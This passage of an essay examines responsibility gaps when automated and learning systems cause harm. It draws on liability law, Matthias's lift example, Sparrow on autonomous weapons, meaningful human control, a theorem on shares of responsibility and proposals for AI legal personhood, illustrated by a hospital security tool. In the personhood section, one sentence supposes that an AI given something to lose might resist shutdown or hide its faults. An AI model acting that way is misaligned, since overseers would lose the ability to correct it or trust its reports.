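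But the directive would not have compensated the subpostmasters, because it covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not wrongful prosecution or false debts. It would not compensate a traveller kept off a flight by a watchlist either. It also applies mainly to manufacturers. If the vendor's model was sound and the hospital chose a reckless threshold, the patient would have to sue the hospital under national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to help people bring such claims over AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

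### Does having to pay make anyone assess the risk?

In theory, an organisation that expects to pay for accidents will try to prevent them. Suppose the hospital's tool causes injuries worth an average of €100,000 a year, and the hospital could prevent them for €30,000. If every injured patient sued the hospital and won, prevention would be cheaper. If only one in five did, the hospital could expect to pay €20,000, and a manager who looked only at the budget would leave the tool as it was.

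Sharing liability further weakens the hospital's incentive to prevent harm. If the vendor paid half of each award, prevention would save the hospital money only if more than 60% of patients won their claims. The vendor might reason the same way about its half, and both could decide not to spend €30,000 to prevent €100,000 of harm.

These calculations also work only if somebody has already noticed the hazard and estimated it. Liability makes mistakes more expensive, but it doesn't assign anyone to look for them. Knight Capital stood to bear its own trading losses, yet it never asked whether its order-routing program could send unwanted orders.

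Liability can encourage risk assessment indirectly. An insurer may demand an assessment before it sells a policy, and the new European rules on evidence give manufacturers a reason to keep good records. But liability can also discourage people from writing down honest assessments, as industry leaders feared during the SolarWinds case.

A legal duty to assess risk beforehand is more direct. When the AI Act's high-risk rules eventually apply, providers will have to identify foreseeable risks, keep the assessment current, and judge that the residual risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. Public bodies and some companies that use these systems will also have to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first use. But under the Act the provider judges the residual risk, and it may know its model's error rate without knowing what a particular hospital has connected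 to its network.

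## Is there a gap that no assignment of responsibility can close?

A law can require a hospital to appoint an overseer or pay for an injury, but it cannot make anyone deserve the blame. Some philosophers argue that when certain machines do harm, nobody deserves the blame, even if people divided up the duties carefully beforehand. If they are right, naming an owner for such a machine might only create a scapegoat.

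### Can anyone control a machine that keeps learning?

Andreas Matthias (2004) started this debate in *The responsibility gap* by arguing that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives. The manual for an ordinary machine gives the operator that control by specifying what the machine will do. If the machine behaves as the manual describes, the operator is responsible for the result, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer is. A learning machine changes its own rules as it works, so no manual can specify its behaviour. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold either the operator or the manufacturer responsible, because neither can predict what the machine will do.

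One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may have proved that waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but the system learns by trial and error, so it has to make mistakes along the way. Matthias thinks society can't realistically do without such machines and will therefore have to face the gap.

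The hospital's security tool fits this argument only partly, because its model had finished learning before the hospital bought it. The security team could have predicted that the tool would sometimes disconnect a healthy machine, but nobody could have predicted that it would disconnect the pump server that night. Matthias does not think the first kind of prediction settles who is responsible. He writes in a footnote that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, this does not guarantee that a lift will make no errors. In another footnote, he concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without properly advertising their dangers. He treats that as a separate point, but a risk assessment is supposed to inform decisions about whether to sell, buy or switch on a machine.

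A tool that kept learning on the hospital's network would be a harder case. Its false alarm rate could shift without anyone changing a setting, and the estimate of one wrongful disconnection in seven years would then be out of date. But someone could still measure the rate every month and turn the tool off if it rose too far.

### Weapons with reasons of their own

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) makes a related argument about war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome. His first premise is that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that we owe our enemies that much respect, and that their families are entitled to know who killed them and why.

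Sparrow's second premise is that if an agent's actions come from its own goals, nobody else is responsible for them. That rules out the programmers, who built the aircraft to make its own choices, and the commander, who sent it into battle but did not choose this attack. The machine chose the attack, but Sparrow finds it hard to see how anyone could hold a machine responsible. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

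Sparrow accepts that nobody may be responsible for some accidents in war, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. He also exempts weapons that only find their own way to a target. The Patriot batteries of 2003 were not autonomous in his sense, because they applied criteria that people had written. Nor is the hospital's tool, which has no goals of its own. He expects that requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, until battles became too fast to keep that person involved.

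The second premise is doubtful. Employees make their own choices, yet the law can hold their employer liable. A general who sends undisciplined troops into a village deserves some blame for what the troops choose to do there. But the blame is for sending them, and Sparrow could reply that each victim's family deserves an answer about that particular death.

### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that Matthias and Sparrow concentrate on one of four gaps. They also argue that learning machines did not create this gap, since large bureaucracies have long left nobody to blame.

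| Gap | What is missing | How it could appear in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Every team has a fair excuse |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons to one another | The security team cannot explain the model's score to the ward |
| Public accountability | Public officials who can explain their actions to a forum | The vendor keeps its model secret, so a public hospital cannot explain the disconnection |
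| Active responsibility | People who know they should prevent harm, and are able and willing to | Nobody asks which machines treat patients |

The last gap matters most for risk assessment because it is the only one that concerns what people do before anything goes wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe two forms. Some people don't realise they have a duty, like a manager who sincerely believes a product's side effects are not her concern. Others know their duty but lack the training to fulfil it or the strength to resist pressure from their superiors. A written list of duties would help the manager but might do little for the others.

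The two accountability gaps also affect risk assessment. Teams that cannot explain their systems to each other will struggle to find hazards that arise between those systems. A forum's questions can also expose a bad estimate. The culpability gap matters mainly for blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people who can escape blame have less reason to make a system safe. That is plausible, but the experiments on accountability give it only mixed support.

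Better explanations of the model would not close all four gaps, because even a perfect account of the pump server's score would not have told the security team what the server did. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci instead propose "meaningful human control", which has two conditions. A system must respond to the reasons of the people who matter (tracking), and at least one person must understand its abilities and limits and know that others may rightly hold them responsible for it (tracing). The hospital's tool failed the tracking condition because it responded to the security team's reasons but not to the clinical engineers'. It probably failed the tracing condition too, because nobody who understood its false alarms knew that they might have to answer for the pumps. Tracing is close to ownership, but an owner must also have the authority to stop the tool.

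### Tracing blame back to an earlier choice

Daniel Tigard (2021) and Peter Königs (2022) doubt that there is any special gap. Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023) link both to a reply based on drunk driving. A drunk driver may have no control over the car at the moment of a crash, but we still blame him because he chose to drink. Similarly, people who switch on a machine they cannot predict can be held responsible for switching it on. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept a version of this and think we can fairly blame a commander who knowingly uses an unpredictable system that then unlawfully kills civilians.

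The reply works less well for the hospital. Drivers know that drinking is dangerous, but the security team approved its tool with office computers in mind. The team knew about false alarms but not that one could stop a pump. We could blame them for not asking only if asking was their job, and nobody had assigned it to them. Tracing blame back therefore works best when somebody has already assigned the duties.

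Munch and colleagues accept that a government that automates a decision is at least partly responsible for what follows, but they doubt that automating it makes the government fully responsible for every later error. Few people would say that a hospital director who approved a well-tested tool personally wronged each patient it affected.

### Are some gaps acceptable, or even welcome?

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that society already tolerates some culpability gaps. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone involved took reasonable precautions, and then nobody is to blame. They would accept the same for intelligent machines if the risk is as low as technology allows and the technology minimises the risk to each person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this leaves engineers to decide how safe is safe enough. They point out that courts have moved away from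 letting doctors alone define acceptable medical care. In the hospital, a security team that had done its technical best could honestly believe it was blameless, while patients reasonably thought the threshold was reckless.

John Danaher goes further and welcomes some gaps. People sometimes face tragic choices in which every option sacrifices something important. In a passage that Munch and colleagues quote, he argues that machines allow "delegation with reduced moral and psychological costs". An analyst at the hospital might have to choose at 3 a.m. between leaving a suspected intruder among patients' records and cutting off a machine that may be treating someone. With the tool, she doesn't have to make that choice, but the hospital already made much the same one when it set the threshold, so automation moves the burden to someone else. This could still be an improvement, because whoever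 sets the threshold has weeks to think about it and can ask the clinical engineers for advice.

Munch and colleagues offer a broader argument. They imagine a government that can have either officials or an AI system decide who receives financial aid, with both making the same number and kinds of errors. Every wrongful refusal harms an applicant. If an official made it, being responsible for the wrongdoing also harms the official. It can bring punishment and guilt, and they argue that it makes the official's life go worse even if nobody finds out. The government therefore has some reason to prefer the AI system. They accept that other reasons may outweigh this one, and that it may still be right to avoid gaps in most real cases.

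This is a reason to spare officials blame, but an applicant whom the system wrongly refuses still needs someone who can reverse the decision, and the government needs someone to notice if refusals suddenly double. The government could relieve hundreds of officials of individual decisions and still put one of them in charge of the error rate. The assumption of equal accuracy is also questionable, because a system may stay accurate only if somebody feels obliged to keep checking it.

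### A theorem about shares of responsibility

In April 2026, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, turned the dispute into mathematics. They assume that after any outcome we can divide responsibility among the people and AI systems involved, and they propose four rules, or axioms, for doing it fairly:

- **Attributability:** nobody bears responsibility for an outcome they did not help to cause.
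- **Foreseeability:** nobody's share is larger than the probability with which they could have predicted the outcome.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one participant has more than a trivial share.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 100%.

The theorem applies to feedback loops in which people and AI systems keep responding to one another. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure each AI system's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Call the lowest result in the loop *A*. Under their assumptions, some outcomes arise only from the loop as a whole, and no participant can predict these with a probability above 1 − *A*. By the second axiom, nobody's share can exceed 1 − *A* either, so *n* participants can bear at most

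*n*(1 − *A*).

Completeness requires the participants' maximum shares to add up to at least 1, which is impossible if the system's autonomy, *A*, is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of participants. With three participants and *A* = 0.7, each can bear at most 30%, leaving 10% that no one can fairly take. The contradiction does not depend on the third axiom. More audits won't remove it unless they also reduce the system's autonomy.

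In Tibebu and Shemtaga's medical example, a doctor and two AI systems form a loop in which *A* is 0.175, far below the limit of 0.667. Their automated trading example comes close, at 0.621. They chose these figures as illustrations, and they used 3,000 simulated systems to test whether the mathematics is consistent, not whether real organisations behave this way.

The hospital's tool disconnected the pump server before anyone could respond, so there was no loop that night. Even if the tool adapted to the network team's responses, its autonomy could be low. If an analyst would have approved 95% of its disconnections, *A* would be at most about 0.05, below the limit of 0.5 for a loop of two. By this test, the theorem cannot explain the hospital's gap, because a fair division of responsibility was possible and people had neglected to make one.

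### Which axiom could an organisation give up?

The second axiom is the easiest to give up, because it leads to strange results even without AI. Suppose a man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, fires at someone and kills them. He could predict only a one-in-six chance of the death, so the axiom limits his share of responsibility to a sixth. Nobody else helped cause the death, so the other five-sixths would belong to no one. Most people would hold him fully responsible, because he knew the risk and took it.

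Organisations take known risks all the time. In the hospital example, the chance of wrongly disconnecting a treatment machine on a given day is 0.0004. It would be absurd to limit the responsibility of whoever accepted that risk to 0.04%. A better rule would base responsibility on whether the person knew, or should have known, how large the risk was.

An organisation could instead give up completeness and accept that part of the blame belongs to nobody. Insurance could still compensate the victim. Giving up attributability would be worse, because the organisation could then blame a person who had no influence over the outcome, as happens in a moral crumple zone. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest holding groups collectively responsible, as courts do when they make each of several defendants liable for the whole harm. An organisation can also keep all four axioms by giving the system less autonomy,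 but somebody needs the authority to make that decision.

### Could the machine answer for itself?

If no person can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does, perhaps the machine itself should be. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at the AI developer Google DeepMind, 2025) treats legal personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that lawmakers can separate. On this view, an AI agent could hold money and be sued without being conscious or having the right to vote.

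Leibo and colleagues consider an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it does harm, there may be nobody to sue. Courts have long faced a similar problem with ships, whose owners may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies. In those cases, courts can seize the ship itself and sell it to pay a claim. Leibo and colleagues suggest registering certain agents, requiring them to hold money or insurance, and withdrawing the registration of those that do harm. They doubt that requiring a named human owner would be enough, because owners can disappear or argue that they could not foresee what the agent did.

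The main objection is that this could shield the people behind the machine. One of Leibo and colleagues' models is the *peculium* of Roman law, a fund that a slave owner provided for a slave's business dealings. The owner could lose no more than the value of the fund. Suppose the hospital's tool causes €100,000 of injuries a year, the hospital could prevent them for €30,000, and its liability stops at a fund of €20,000. The hospital would save money by letting the injuries continue. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also warn that legal personhood for machines would draw attention away from the people who should prevent harm. Matthias himself told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

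It is also unclear what punishing an AI system would achieve. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) points out that such a system has no career to lose and that prison cannot deter it, so the consequences fall on the people and institutions around it. Giving it something to lose might backfire, because it could then resist being shut down or hide its faults. Another problem, which Leibo and colleagues recognise, is that an agent could copy itself and return under a new identity.

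Personhood would add nothing in the hospital case, because a patient can easily find both the hospital and the vendor. It is more useful for agents with no traceable owner, but registration and a compulsory deposit could achieve much of the benefit without treating the agent as a person. Lawmakers could also have the deposit add to the owner's liability instead of limiting it.

### Blame afterwards, duties beforehand

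Most of this dispute depends on whether we are asking who deserves blame for an outcome or whom we can put in charge of the risk in advance. Blame usually requires someone who could have foreseen or prevented the outcome, and Matthias may be right that sometimes nobody could. Managing a risk requires less. The hospital's head of security most needs the kind of statistic that Matthias dismissed in his footnote, showing roughly how often the tool makes mistakes and how much harm they do. She also needs the authority to change the threshold or switch the tool off. She does not have to predict which machine it will disconnect, or when.

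Suppose she consults the clinical engineers, exempts the most important machines and accepts a small remaining risk, but a pump still fails. Perhaps nobody deserves blame, but she still has to explain why the hospital accepted the risk and decide whether to keep accepting it. If she had never asked which machines treat patients, she could deserve blame, because asking was now her job. Assigning the duty in advance therefore makes a culpability gap less likely, though it cannot rule one out.

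This distinction does not fully answer Sparrow. A commander who tells a grieving family that the army expected one mistaken attack in every 10,000 has described a policy but has not given them a reason for killing their son. Anyone who thinks the family is owed such a reason may still conclude that armies should not use these weapons. Some new systems may also be so unpredictable that nobody can estimate their error rate, but an owner can still refuse to use them. Matthias thought society could not realistically give up learning machines, but a hospital can set its security tool to send alerts and let a person decide what to disconnect.
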